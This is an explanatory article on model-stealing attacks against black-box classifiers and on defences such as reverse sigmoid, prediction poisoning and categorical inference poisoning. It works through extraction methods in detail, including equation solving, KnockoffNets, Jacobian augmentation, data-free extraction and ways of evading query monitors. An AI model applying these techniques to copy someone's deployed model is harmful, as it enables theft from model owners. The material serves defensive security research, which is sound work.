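# Defending black-box models against stealing by categorical inference poisoning

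## What model stealing is and how a false answer can hinder it

Model stealing is the copying of a machine-learning model by someone who can only send it inputs and collect its answers. To defend against this, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Categorical Inference Poisoning* that the model's owner sort incoming inputs by type and falsify some of the answers. Anyone who trains a model on those answers gets a poor copy that carries a mark the owner can recognise.

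Model stealing, or model extraction, became a practical worry once companies began to sell predictions, charging customers per query while keeping the model on their own servers. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that this arrangement gives little secrecy. With 650 queries, in 70 seconds, they rebuilt a simple model that they had set up on Amazon's service, and their copy matched it on every input they tested. Some attackers steal a model to avoid the fees and the expense of collecting data and training their own. Others use the copy to find messages that slip past a spam filter, or traces of the private data behind the model. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, call the first motive theft and the second reconnaissance.

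### From an input to an answer

Most research on the subject concerns classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Suppose a neural network sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes. For one photograph, its last layer produces three raw numbers, called logits: 2.5 for cat, 1.5 for dog and 0.5 for fox. A function called softmax turns these into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit, which gives 12.18, 4.48 and 1.65, then divides each result by their sum, 18.31, to get 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for fox. This list of probabilities is the posterior, and the class with the highest probability, cat, is the label.

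Each step discards information. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves the posterior unchanged, so a user who sees only the posterior cannot tell how large the logits were, though the owner can. A user who sees only the label "cat" cannot tell this photograph from one that the network classed as a cat with a probability of 0.99.

The deployed network is the victim model, and the copy that an attacker trains on its answers is the surrogate. With black-box access, a user can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's weights or training data. Label-only access is narrower because the classifier returns only its top class, without probabilities. Withholding the probabilities is the obvious first defence, but it is weak. Tramèr and colleagues found that it raised the number of queries they needed, by up to a hundred times for some kinds of model, but that they could still copy the models.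 In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tested image classifiers and in many cases found a difference of less than 1% between surrogates trained on the full set of probabilities and those trained on labels alone.

An in-distribution (ID) query resembles the victim's training data, such as an ordinary photograph of a cat, a dog or a fox for the network above. A photograph of a lorry is an out-of-distribution (OOD) query, and the network will still divide its probability among the three animals. Attackers who lack suitable data have to rely on OOD queries, and several defences assume that attackers are in this position. Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, warn that this assumption may not hold in practice. Photographs of cats are plentiful, and a thief usually lacks the labels rather than the images. Zhang and colleagues drop the assumption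 and allow the attacker plenty of ID data.

An attacker's query budget is the number of queries they can send or afford. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of the field, gives the example of a service with 1,000 free queries a day, where an attack that needs 3,000 queries takes three days and costs nothing. Orekondy and colleagues gave their attackers 50,000 queries. At $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the lowest price Google allowed model owners to charge in 2016, such an attack would have cost $25.

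### What counts as a successful copy

An attacker's most ambitious aim is to recover the victim's parameters, the numbers set during training. This is feasible for very simple models, because each answer that contains a probability gives the attacker an equation in the unknown parameters. Exact recovery is impossible for most modern networks, as Jagielski and colleagues explain. Many networks consist of units that pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling the weights and bias that feed such a unit and halving the weights on its output leaves the network's function unchanged, so no query can distinguish the two versions. For example, a unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 turns an input of 1 into 6, and so does a unit with weights of 4 and 1.5.

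An attacker who sees only the victim's answers can therefore at best obtain a network that gives the same output as the victim on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues call such a network functionally equivalent, and they show that extracting one can take an impractical number of queries. They construct two-layer networks, 3k units wide, for which the number of queries grows as p to the power k, where p is the number of values that one input feature can take. A pixel in an ordinary image has 256 possible values, so k = 10 already means about 10²⁴ queries. These networks are contrived worst cases, and in the same paper they extract functionally equivalent copies of some two-layer networks.

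Most attackers need less. Someone who wants a product to use or sell needs a surrogate that is about as accurate as the victim, but it does not have to make the same mistakes. Someone preparing an attack on the victim wants the surrogate to match the victim's behaviour on each input, including its errors, because an input that fools the surrogate is useful only if it also fools the victim.

Each of these aims has its own measure. Surrogate accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the surrogate gives the true label. Agreement is the share on which it gives the victim's label, true or not. Take 100 test photographs, of which the victim classifies 90 correctly:

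| Surrogate | Surrogate accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats every answer of the victim | 90% | 100% |
| Classifies all 100 correctly | 100% | 90% |
| Errs on 10 photographs that the victim classifies correctly, and on no others | 90% | 80% |

The last row shows why equal accuracy is poor evidence of a faithful copy. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that agreement also has a practical advantage, because an attacker can measure it on any inputs without knowing the true labels.

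A copy rarely agrees with its victim on every input, even under ideal conditions. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the attacker had all the victim's training data and training settings, yet the copy agreed with the victim on no more than 93.4% of inputs. A shortfall of a few percentage points therefore does not prove that a defence has worked. It is more useful to compare the copy with one trained in the same way on undefended answers.

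### What a false answer does

Orekondy and colleagues start from the difference between an honest user, who reads a classifier's answer and acts on it, and a thief, who trains a network on it. The hope behind inference poisoning is that a false answer can do much more damage in training than in ordinary use.

The damage comes about as follows. The attacker collects pairs, each an input x with the posterior y that the victim returned, and trains the surrogate f to make a quantity called the cross-entropy loss small. For one pair it is

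H(y, f(x)) = −Σₖ yₖ log f(x)ₖ

where k runs over the classes. For a given y, this sum is smallest when the surrogate's posterior f(x) equals y. Whatever the owner returns is therefore the target of the training. If the owner swaps the first two entries in the example and returns 0.24 for cat, 0.67 for dog and 0.09 for fox, every training step on that photograph pushes the surrogate towards "dog". A gentler falsehood would be 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Its label is still correct, but a surrogate trained on it learns to be unsure about a photograph that the victim classed with some confidence.

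Honest users receive these answers too, so a defence has to account for utility, meaning how accurate and informative the victim's answers remain for them. Orekondy and colleagues and Mazeika and colleagues both measure utility by the accuracy of the answers on test inputs and by the distance between the true posterior and the returned one. Mazeika and colleagues use the sum of the absolute differences, which has a maximum of 2. By this measure, the swapped answer lies 0.86 from the truth and the gentler one 0.54. The gentler answer does not reduce accuracy, but it still harms a user who acts only on probabilities above 0.6. Cutting the posterior short also harms honest users. Mazeika and colleagues report that in 2022 the language-model services of OpenAI and AI21 returned 2% and 0.03% of the available probabilities, which left honest users without information they could have used.

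Some terms in this field are easy to confuse. Jagielski and colleagues and Oliynyk and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean agreement, while Zhang and colleagues use "model fidelity" to mean utility. A high figure is bad for the owner in the first sense and good in the second. "Surrogate" also has two meanings. Orekondy and colleagues and Mazeika and colleagues use it for a network that the defender keeps as a stand-in for the attacker's unknown one.

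### Answering without knowing who asks

A prediction service has to answer each query at once. Orekondy and colleagues assume that the owner does not know whether a query is malicious or what method the attacker uses, and alters each answer without looking at earlier ones. Because the defence does not depend on earlier answers, an attacker gains nothing by spreading queries over many accounts. Mazeika and colleagues add that the owner may never notice an attacker who imitates ordinary customers. The defence therefore has to run all the time, and honest users receive altered answers even when nobody is trying to steal the model.

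The attacker has more time than the model's owner, who must choose a false answer at the moment of replying. The attacker can store the answers for weeks, compare those for similar inputs and discard any that look odd. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes the Smoothing Attack, which averages the victim's predictions over several altered versions of the same input so that the distortions partly cancel. Zhang and colleagues likewise assume an attacker who can adjust the training data after the victim has labelled it. A false answer therefore has to remain effective after such checks and adjustments.

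A more basic difficulty is that honest users pay for the same information a thief needs. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) cites theoretical work by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, who concluded that extraction is inevitable even when the victim returns only labels and randomises some of them. Any reasonably accurate model leaks some information. This undermines promises of complete protection, but it does not establish how many queries a good copy takes or how good a copy the thief can afford. Oliynyk and colleagues take the practical view that a defence can succeed by degrees. It is often enough to make the copy too poor to be useful to the thief.

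### Two kinds of poisoning

In machine-learning security, poisoning usually means an attack on training data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of such attacks, defines it as manipulation of the training data that compromises the model's performance at test time. For example, an outsider might add mislabelled pictures to a collection that a company later uses to train a model. The company is the victim, and its model is damaged from the start.

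In inference poisoning, the model's owner, rather than an attacker, does the poisoning, by altering the answers the model gives during inference, when the finished model runs on new inputs. The model's weights don't change. The altered answers do harm only if someone else collects them and trains a model on them. Inference poisoning therefore uses the mechanism of data poisoning to defend against model extraction. Security taxonomies treat these as separate attacks. For example, *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, lists them separately.

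The owner can pursue both of the usual goals of data poisoning. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish poisoning that raises a model's error rate from poisoning that plants a backdoor, a trained response to particular inputs that the poisoner can trigger later. An owner who plants a backdoor in a surrogate can use it as evidence of copying. But the owner has less control than an ordinary data poisoner, because the thief chooses the inputs and the owner controls only the answers.

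### Other ways to defend a model

Falsified answers are one defence among several, and Mazeika and colleagues recommend combining different kinds. An owner can monitor queries for suspicious patterns and block the account behind them. *Model-Guardian* (2025) faults such detectors for low accuracy and a high false positive rate, the share of honest queries that a defence treats as suspicious, and notes that attackers can evade them by breaking up the sequence of malicious queries. Another approach leaves the answers intact but makes each query more burdensome. *Let Them Steal* (2026) gives the example of proof-of-work schemes, which require the user's computer to perform a calculation before it receives an answer. After a theft, the owner can check a suspected copy for a watermark or other telltale property, but *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) points out that such checks only provide evidence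 of theft and do not prevent it. Changing the answers is the only one of these methods that makes the copy worse, but *Let Them Steal* notes that stronger distortion also does more harm to honest users.

Categorical inference poisoning combines a detector, false answers and an ownership mark. Zhang and colleagues use an energy score (ES) to separate out-of-distribution (OOD) queries from in-distribution (ID) ones. In poisoning for performance degradation (PPD), they falsify the answers to OOD queries, strongly when the score is high and weakly when it is low. In poisoning for backdooring (PBD), they use a reliability score (RS) to find difficult ID queries and give false answers that plant a backdoor in the surrogate as the ownership mark.

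## How attackers copy a classifier from its answers

An attacker who wants to copy a classifier sends it chosen inputs and stores each input with the answer it receives. The attacker then trains a surrogate on these pairs and chooses the next inputs based on where the surrogate is still unsure. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li et al., 2025) describes extraction as this kind of iterative refinement, in which earlier answers help the attacker design more informative queries and so need fewer of them. Some attackers go through the loop only once, with a single large batch of inputs, while others repeat it thousands of times.

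In the training step, the attacker looks for surrogate parameters θ that make the average divergence over the n stored pairs small:

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ D(yᵢ, f_θ(xᵢ))

Here yᵢ is the victim's answer to input xᵢ, f_θ(xᵢ) is the surrogate's answer, and D measures how far apart the two answers are. A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σₖ yₖ log(yₖ / fₖ). It differs from the cross-entropy loss only by a term that depends on the victim's answer alone, so minimising one minimises the other. Engineers call the same procedure knowledge distillation when they use it to compress a large network of their own into a smaller one. *CREDIT* (2026) describes distillation as the most common way to extract a model.

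Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, define the attacker's goal as the highest possible agreement with the victim on inputs from the victim's own domain. But the attacker can measure disagreement, and so minimise it, only on the inputs at hand. A surrogate may match the victim on every stored pair and still fail on photographs of cats if none of the stored inputs looked like a cat. Much of the research on attacks therefore concerns where the inputs come from.

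### Solving for the parameters

The simplest models require no training loop. Tramèr and colleagues began with binary logistic regression, which multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight, adds a constant β and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Anyone who knows p can reverse the conversion:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

The attacker knows the left side and the input x, so each answer gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and β. So d + 1 independent equations determine the model.

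Take d = 2, and suppose that the hidden parameters are w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and β = 0.5. The attacker sends three queries:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Returned probability | log(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + β = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + β = −0.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. This method works only if the three points do not lie on one line. For example, the queries (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) would reveal β and the sum of the weights, but not each weight. Random points almost never lie on one line, so the attacker can choose all three without seeing any answers and send them in one batch.

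Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and at most 113, to copy the binary models they attacked, which would have cost less than $0.10 at Google's prices. The number of queries does not depend on the amount of training data, so a customer could have a service train a model on an enormous dataset and then copy it with d + 1 predictions.

With neural networks the equations are no longer linear, and no formula solves them. Tramèr and colleagues searched numerically for parameters that fitted the answers, which amounts to training a surrogate. For a small network with 2,225 unknown parameters, 1,112 queries produced a copy that agreed with the victim on 98.2% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries, or five per parameter, raised this to 99.96%. ResNet-34, an image classifier of ordinary size, has about 21 million parameters, so the same ratio would mean over 100 million queries. Attackers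 of such networks try to imitate the victim's behaviour instead of recovering its parameters.

### Photographs unrelated to the task

*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) considers an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's training data or internal structure, or even what its output classes mean. In the attack, usually called KnockoffNets, the attacker sends the victim public photographs of any kind and trains a network on the photographs and the victim's answers. The victims were classifiers for the image collections Caltech256, CUBS200, Indoor67 and Diabetic5. According to the abstract, random images from a different distribution than the victim's training data were enough to make a copy that performed well, even when the copy had a different architecture, and a reasonable copy of a popular commercial image-analysis service cost as little as $30. A version that learned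 which photographs to send next needed fewer queries in some settings.

Pictures of furniture can teach a network to recognise birds, probably because the victim responds to shapes, colours and textures wherever they occur, so the probabilities it returns for a picture of a chair still depend on them. The surrogate learns these responses and can use them to recognise birds.

This only works if the pictures contain something the victim responds to, and Truong and colleagues measured how much that matters. Their victim classified CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 95.5% accuracy. Queries from CIFAR-100, a related collection with different classes, produced a surrogate with 93.5% accuracy. Pictures of house numbers gave at most 66.6%, and handwritten digits at most 37.2%. The queries can be less suitable when the task is easier. When the victim classified house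 numbers, random noise was enough to train a surrogate with over 84% accuracy.

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) tested KnockoffNets again, with queries from ImageNet, a very large public collection of photographs. According to *Attackers Can Do Better*, the copy of a CIFAR-10 victim with 94.6% accuracy reached 88.2% in this test, after 100,000 queries answered with full probabilities. The copy began as a public network that already classified photographs well, so some of its skill did not come from the victim's answers. A survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), notes that the attack still worked when the victim and the copy had different architectures, provided that both started from pretrained networks.

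### Inputs grown from a few seeds

An attacker with a handful of ID images can manufacture more. In Jacobian-based augmentation, which Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, summarise, the attacker trains a first surrogate on the seed images and then alters each image x as follows:

x′ = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x)))

L is the surrogate's loss on the image. Its gradient with respect to x shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, and λ sets the size of the step. With λ = 0.1, a pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.6 or 0.4. Because the attacker owns the surrogate, computing x′ requires no queries to the victim. The attacker then queries the victim for the label of x′, adds the new pair to the collection and retrains the surrogate. Each round doubles the collection,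 so 100 seeds become 3,200 inputs after five rounds.

The altered images lie close to the surrogate's boundaries between classes, where it is most easily misled, and the victim's answers correct those boundaries. This suits an attacker who wants to craft inputs that fool the victim, but it is less useful for building a rival product. *D-ADD* (2025) states that such attacks try to approximate the victim's boundaries rather than reproduce its function, and that the copies are much less accurate than those from other attacks. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) reports that the method succeeded only on small datasets.

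*Attackers Can Do Better* more recently tested a related technique, also with unimpressive results. It pushed artificially generated images towards the surrogate's decision boundaries before sending them to CIFAR-10 victims, with budgets from 1,000 to 45,000 queries. Compared with using the same number of unaltered images, this changed surrogate accuracy by between −3.6 and +3.0 percentage points. With the largest budget, the copy of a victim with 93.6% accuracy reached 78.0%.

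### A generator trained without data

Truong and colleagues went further and assumed an attacker with no images at all. In their method, data-free model extraction (DFME), a second network called the generator, G, turns random noise z into an image G(z). The victim V and the surrogate S both classify this image, and the two networks that the attacker controls then train against each other:

min over S, max over G: E_z [ L( V(G(z)), S(G(z)) ) ]

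L is the disagreement between the two answers, and E_z is the average over the random noise. The attacker trains the surrogate to reduce this disagreement and the generator to increase it by producing images on which the surrogate is still wrong. The attacker alternates between the two networks, training each for a few steps at a time, until the query budget runs out.

The method depends on a suitable L. With the KL divergence, the slope of the loss shrinks as the surrogate approaches the victim, which leaves little signal for training the generator. Truong and colleagues instead used the sum of the absolute differences between the two networks' logits. The victim returns only probabilities, but their logarithms equal the logits up to a shared constant. For the photograph with logits of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, the logarithms of the exact probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Subtracting their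 average gives 1, 0 and −1, which are the original logits minus 1.5.

The surrogate's updates are ordinary training, because the victim's answer is a fixed target. The generator's updates are harder. They require the gradient of L with respect to the image, and L depends on the victim, whose weights the attacker cannot see. The attacker therefore estimates this gradient from extra queries, by a method called forward differences. The attacker moves the image a tiny distance ε in a random direction u, queries the victim again and sees how much L has changed. For an image of d numbers and m random directions of length 1, the estimate is

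∇ₓL ≈ (1/m) Σⱼ d · [L(x + εuⱼ) − L(x)] / ε · uⱼ

If L rises from 0.800 to 0.803 for ε = 0.001, the slope in that direction is 3, and the generator's next update should favour images altered in that direction. The factor d is needed because a random direction captures, on average, only 1/d of the gradient. The attacker can compute the gradient from the image back to the generator's weights exactly, since the generator is the attacker's own network.

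Estimating the slope for the image's numbers instead of the generator's weights saves many queries, because a generator has millions of weights and a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers. Measuring the slope for each number separately would still take 3,072 extra queries per image, but Truong and colleagues found that much cruder estimates were good enough to train the generator.

The attack was still expensive. It reached 99% of a house-number classifier's accuracy with 2 million queries, and 92% of the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy (about 88% in absolute terms) with 20 million. At Google's minimum price in 2016, these attacks would have cost $1,000 and $10,000.

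Later attackers found ways to make images that required fewer queries. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) compared several attacks, each limited to 5,000 queries, on a CIFAR-10 victim with 93.9% accuracy. DFME and four similar methods produced copies that were between 10.7% and 13.4% accurate, little better than guessing among ten classes. An attack that took its images from a diffusion model, a type of network that generates realistic pictures, reached 88.8%. On ImageSquawk, a subset of ImageNet, the same attack reached 83.6% with 30 queries, against the victim's 92.4%. Thirty answers give little information about a classifier, so most of this copy's ability presumably came from the realism of the generated pictures.

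Such figures are hard to compare across papers because they rarely measure the same thing. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks, does not rank extraction methods across papers because the experiments differ in several factors at once, including the attacker's data, the surrogate's architecture and the precision of the answers. It recommends plotting agreement against the number of queries, since a single final accuracy may not show whether a technique saves ten queries or millions.

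### What an attacker loses when only labels come back

Equation solving fails when the attacker sees only labels. In the example with two inputs, the attacker learns from each label only which side of the line 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 = 0 a point lies on. The attacker can still find this line by searching. The points (0, 0) and (0, 1) get different labels, so the line passes between them. By repeatedly querying the midpoint and halving the interval, the attacker can locate the crossing, at x₂ = 0.5, to within a thousandth in ten steps. Finding a second crossing the same way determines the line.

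The attacker now needs ten queries or more to find one point on the boundary, whereas a single probability gave an exact equation. The attacker also cannot learn the scale of the parameters, because weights of 4 and −2 with a constant of 1 produce exactly the same labels. The copy therefore classifies correctly but does not reproduce the victim's confidence.

Tramèr and colleagues tried an older attack of this kind, by Lowd and Meek, which needed about 2,050 queries on average, fifty times as many as with probabilities. They did better by dividing their queries into rounds, training a surrogate after each round, and then querying the points where that surrogate was least certain. With 827 queries on average, the copy agreed with the victim on over 99% of inputs.

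For image classifiers, the loss from using labels instead of probabilities varies a great deal. *Attackers Can Do Better* reviews 44 papers and reports that all those comparing the two kinds of answer got better copies from probabilities. In the second test of KnockoffNets, the copy reached 88.2% with probabilities but only 53.6% with labels, using 100,000 queries in each case. Two data-free attacks in the review, which used 8 million and 20 million queries, lost about 7 and 13 percentage points respectively. In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy and colleagues often found a difference of less than one point.

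The attacker's data probably account for part of this spread. For a clear photograph of a cat, the victim's probability for "cat" is often close to 1, so the label leaves out very little. For a photograph of a lorry, the victim may spread its probabilities over all three animals, and a surrogate trained on the bare label "cat" then learns to give "cat" a much higher probability than the victim did. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports an exception, in which the victim was a medical image classifier with 85.7% accuracy and the queries differed substantially from its training data. Copies trained on labels were slightly better than those trained on probabilities, but both were poor, with accuracies between 35% and 40%. The survey's text and table disagree about the exact figures.

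DFME suffers when the victim returns only labels, as *CaBaGe* (2024) notes. A tiny change to an image almost never changes its label, so the estimated gradient is nearly always zero. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) recounts that DFME's successors changed the generator's objective so that the attacker no longer has to estimate the victim's gradient. *MisGUIDE* (2024) names two data-free attacks, DFMS and DisGUIDE, that work with labels alone.

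### Attackers with in-distribution data

The right kind of photographs helps an attacker more than any of these techniques. *Attackers Can Do Better* measured this with label-only access, using networks pretrained on ImageNet as surrogates. The table below shows the surrogates' accuracies when the victim is a CIFAR-10 classifier with 93.6% accuracy.

| Source of the queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
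|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own dataset | 82.3% | 89.1% | 92.0% | 95.3% |
| Another dataset with the same ten classes | 71.3% | 82.2% | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Images from a diffusion model | 66.1% | 69.4% | 73.7% | 77.1% |

The top row is close to an upper limit, since few attackers have the victim's own training data. The copy even outperforms the victim, because a classifier labels its own training images almost perfectly, so the attacker in effect receives the true labels and trains a pretrained network on them. The middle row shows a more typical attacker, who has suitable photographs but no labels. With 5,000 queries, this attacker does better than the attacker with generated images does with 45,000.

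In one of these experiments, the victim and surrogate had the same architecture, and the attacker used 45,000 images from the victim's dataset. The surrogate reproduced 98.4% of the victim's correct answers on test images but only 21.1% of its errors. A more accurate victim is easier to copy faithfully because it makes fewer errors that a surrogate could miss.

Attackers can also misjudge their success. With 45,000 generated images, the surrogate agreed with the victim on 92.9% of held-out generated images but on only 77.3% of real CIFAR-10 test images. An attacker with the second dataset would have underestimated the agreement, measuring 77.9% when the true figure was 89.6%.

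Zhang and colleagues designed categorical inference poisoning against an attacker at the strong end of this range, who has plenty of in-distribution data, can send unlimited queries, and can filter or alter the labelled set before training. In 2019, Kariyappa and Qureshi had studied weaker attackers. They compared honest users' queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier with those of two attacks, KnockoffNets and Jacobian-based augmentation. The classifier's top probability was high for the honest queries and low for the attackers'. Kariyappa and Qureshi concluded that existing attacks always send out-of-distribution queries, and built a defence that gives false answers to inputs that look unfamiliar.

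Their observation was about attackers who lacked data. If an attacker's images instead come from the same distribution as those of honest users, any test that examines one query at a time flags the same share of both groups' queries. If the owner tolerates a false positive rate of 5%, the defence falsifies about 5% of the attacker's answers too. Out of 45,000 answers, about 2,250 are false and 42,750 are true. A stricter test raises both shares equally. A detector that follows each customer's history has more evidence, but the attacker can split the queries over many accounts.

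Attackers have other options that weaken the defence further. An attacker who can filter the labelled set may train a first surrogate on all of it, discard the pairs where the surrogate strongly disagrees with the stored answer, and train again. An attacker with no query limit can discard true answers along with false ones and replace them all. Attackers can also try to undo the distortion in answers instead of discarding them.

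*Attackers Can Do Better* concludes that monitors should generally not mark images from the victim's own domain as suspicious, because honest customers send them too. It extends this conclusion to realistic images from a diffusion model, so even an attacker without photographs may be able to avoid suspicion.

Attackers who have other data from the victim's domain are more common for some models than for others. Truong and colleagues point out that the most valuable models are often trained on data that are hard to obtain, and suggest that gathering a good substitute may cost nearly as much as training a model from scratch. A defence against OOD queries may therefore cover most realistic attackers on a classifier of rare medical scans. The argument fails for a classifier of everyday objects. *Attackers Can Do Better* considers attackers with such data potentially the most threatening case,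 but only 18% of the papers it reviews tested one. To protect against them, an owner has to falsify some answers to ordinary-looking queries, which honest users also send.

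## Distorting the returned probabilities

An owner who cannot tell a thief's queries from a customer's can slightly alter the probabilities returned for every query. Random noise does relatively little damage to a copy, because a network learns from thousands of answers and errors in different directions largely cancel out. Most of the better defences therefore estimate how a false answer would change the copy's next training step, and return the answer that misdirects it most.

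### How a false answer changes a training step

For the cross-entropy loss, the effect is easy to calculate. Let z be the surrogate's logits, p the posterior that softmax makes from them, and y the answer the victim returned. Since log pₖ = zₖ − log Σⱼ e^(zⱼ) and the entries of y add up to 1, the loss is

H = −Σₖ yₖ zₖ + log Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

and its derivative with respect to zₖ is pₖ − yₖ. The gradient at the logits is therefore p − y. Training moves in the opposite direction, so it raises the logit of every class to which the surrogate gives less probability than the answer does, and lowers the logit where it gives more.

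Suppose an untrained surrogate gives cat, dog and fox a probability of one third each. The victim's true posterior for a photograph is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but the owner returns 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7.

| Answer | Gradient for cat | Gradient for dog | Gradient for fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | −0.37 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| False (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) | 0.23 | 0.13 | −0.37 |

The cosine of the angle between the two gradients is their inner product, −0.153, divided by the product of their lengths, 0.455 each. This gives −0.74, or an angle of about 138 degrees. At 90 degrees, a small step on the false answer would leave the surrogate's loss on the true answer unchanged. This angle is larger, so the step increases that loss and makes the surrogate a worse imitation of the victim.

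It also gives the wrong animal the highest probability. If the owner requires cat to keep the highest probability, the most misleading answer gives just over 0.5 to cat, just under 0.5 to fox and nothing to dog. The angle is then about 69 degrees, and the step still brings the surrogate closer to the victim, though less directly.

Real training changes the network's weights, which in turn changes the logits. The gradient for the weights is the gradient for the logits multiplied by a matrix that depends on the network and the image. The same false answer can therefore turn the weights' gradient by a different angle in each network, and the owner does not know which network the attacker is training.

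### Reverse sigmoid

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, avoided this difficulty by using a fixed formula. They imagined a surrogate that already copied the victim perfectly and looked for the answers that would give it the highest loss. This led them to lower the highest probability and raise the lowest ones:

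ŷₖ = α · ( yₖ − β · [ s(γ · s⁻¹(yₖ)) − ½ ] )

Here s is the sigmoid function, s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), and its inverse is s⁻¹(y) = log(y / (1 − y)). The owner sets the size of the distortion with β and its shape with γ, while α rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

With β = 1 and γ = 0.2, a confident answer of 0.98 for cat, 0.015 for dog and 0.005 for fox becomes 0.63, 0.17 and 0.20. The label is still "cat", but fox now ranks above dog. A less confident answer of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 changes less, to 0.58, 0.24 and 0.18. The formula is also hard to reverse, because two different true probabilities can lead to the same distorted one. With K classes, an attacker may face up to 2^K possible originals for a single answer. The owner only needs to do a short calculation on the K probabilities, without retraining the model or running a second one.

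Lee and colleagues tested the method against attackers who had images from the victim's dataset and sent 19,200 queries. On CIFAR-10, the distortion lowered the copy's agreement with the victim from 82% to 40%, while the victim's accuracy fell from 75% to 73%. On handwritten digits, agreement fell from 93% to 68%.

An attacker who discarded the probabilities and trained on the labels alone did much better, reaching 78% agreement on CIFAR-10. This took 19,200 queries, whereas 4,800 gave the same result with undistorted probabilities, so the defence quadrupled the number of queries needed. Lee and colleagues had expected this, and point out that the same attack works against any defence that keeps the top class correct. They aimed to leave attackers with no better option.

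Mazeika and colleagues later found that reverse sigmoid reduces the victim model's accuracy only slightly, but needs such large distortions to the returned probabilities that they consider it unusable in practice.

### Prediction poisoning

Orekondy and colleagues worked directly on the angle between training steps. In their method, maximising angular deviation (MAD), G is a matrix with one row for each class. Each row is the direction in which the surrogate's weights would have to change to raise the logarithm of that class's probability. An answer y then moves the weights in the direction Gᵀy, and the owner looks for the false answer ỹ that maximises

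‖ Gᵀỹ / ‖Gᵀỹ‖ − Gᵀy / ‖Gᵀy‖ ‖²

This equals 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the true update and the poisoned one. The false answer must be a valid list of probabilities, and its absolute differences from the true one must sum to at most ε. A variant called MAD-argmax also requires the top class to stay the same.

The owner cannot compute G for the attacker's network and so uses a stand-in network. Orekondy and colleagues got the best results from an untrained stand-in with random weights. The method first tries the K answers that give all the probability to a single class and picks the one, y*, with the largest angle. It then returns the mixture (1 − α)y + αy*, with α as large as the limit allows.

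Suppose the true answer is again 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and "fox with certainty" produces the largest angle. That answer is 1.8 away from the true one. With a limit of ε = 0.6, α can be 1/3, and the owner returns 0.47, 0.13 and 0.40. With a limit of 0.9, α can be 1/2, and the owner returns 0.35, 0.10 and 0.55, which makes the top label fox instead of the correct one.

A distortion of size ε moves ε/2 of the probability from some classes to others, so it can shrink the top class's lead by at most ε. The label can therefore change only if that lead is ε or less. Classifiers are usually more confident about honest queries than about an attacker's unrelated photographs, so the same limit can falsify many of the attacker's labels while leaving nearly all of an honest user's labels correct. The honest user's probabilities may still be misleading. If the victim model gives "cat" a probability close to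 1, a limit of 0.99 allows it to return 0.505 for cat and 0.495 for fox, which still counts as accurate because cat remains the top class.

Orekondy and colleagues tested MAD against KnockoffNets, the attack that uses unrelated photographs, with 50,000 queries. For a classifier of 200 bird species, MAD reduced the copy's accuracy from 65.1% to 41.9% and the victim's by two percentage points. For handwritten digits, it reduced the copy's accuracy from 99.1% to 69.8% and the victim's by less than one point.

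In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the researchers gave the defence the attacker's exact weights. At settings that kept the victim's accuracy within 10% of its original level, the average angle between the poisoned and original updates was only 24.9 degrees. Most poisoned updates therefore still pointed in roughly the right direction, and the copy still learned, but more slowly. The average exceeded 90 degrees only when the owner allowed the largest possible distortion, ε = 2, which means returning a wrong answer with complete certainty.

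MAD is also slow, because computing G takes one backward pass per class through the stand-in. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the average time per answer rose from 2 to 9 milliseconds. On a dataset with 256 classes, it rose from 5 to 816 milliseconds, although a more efficient stand-in reduced this to about 300.

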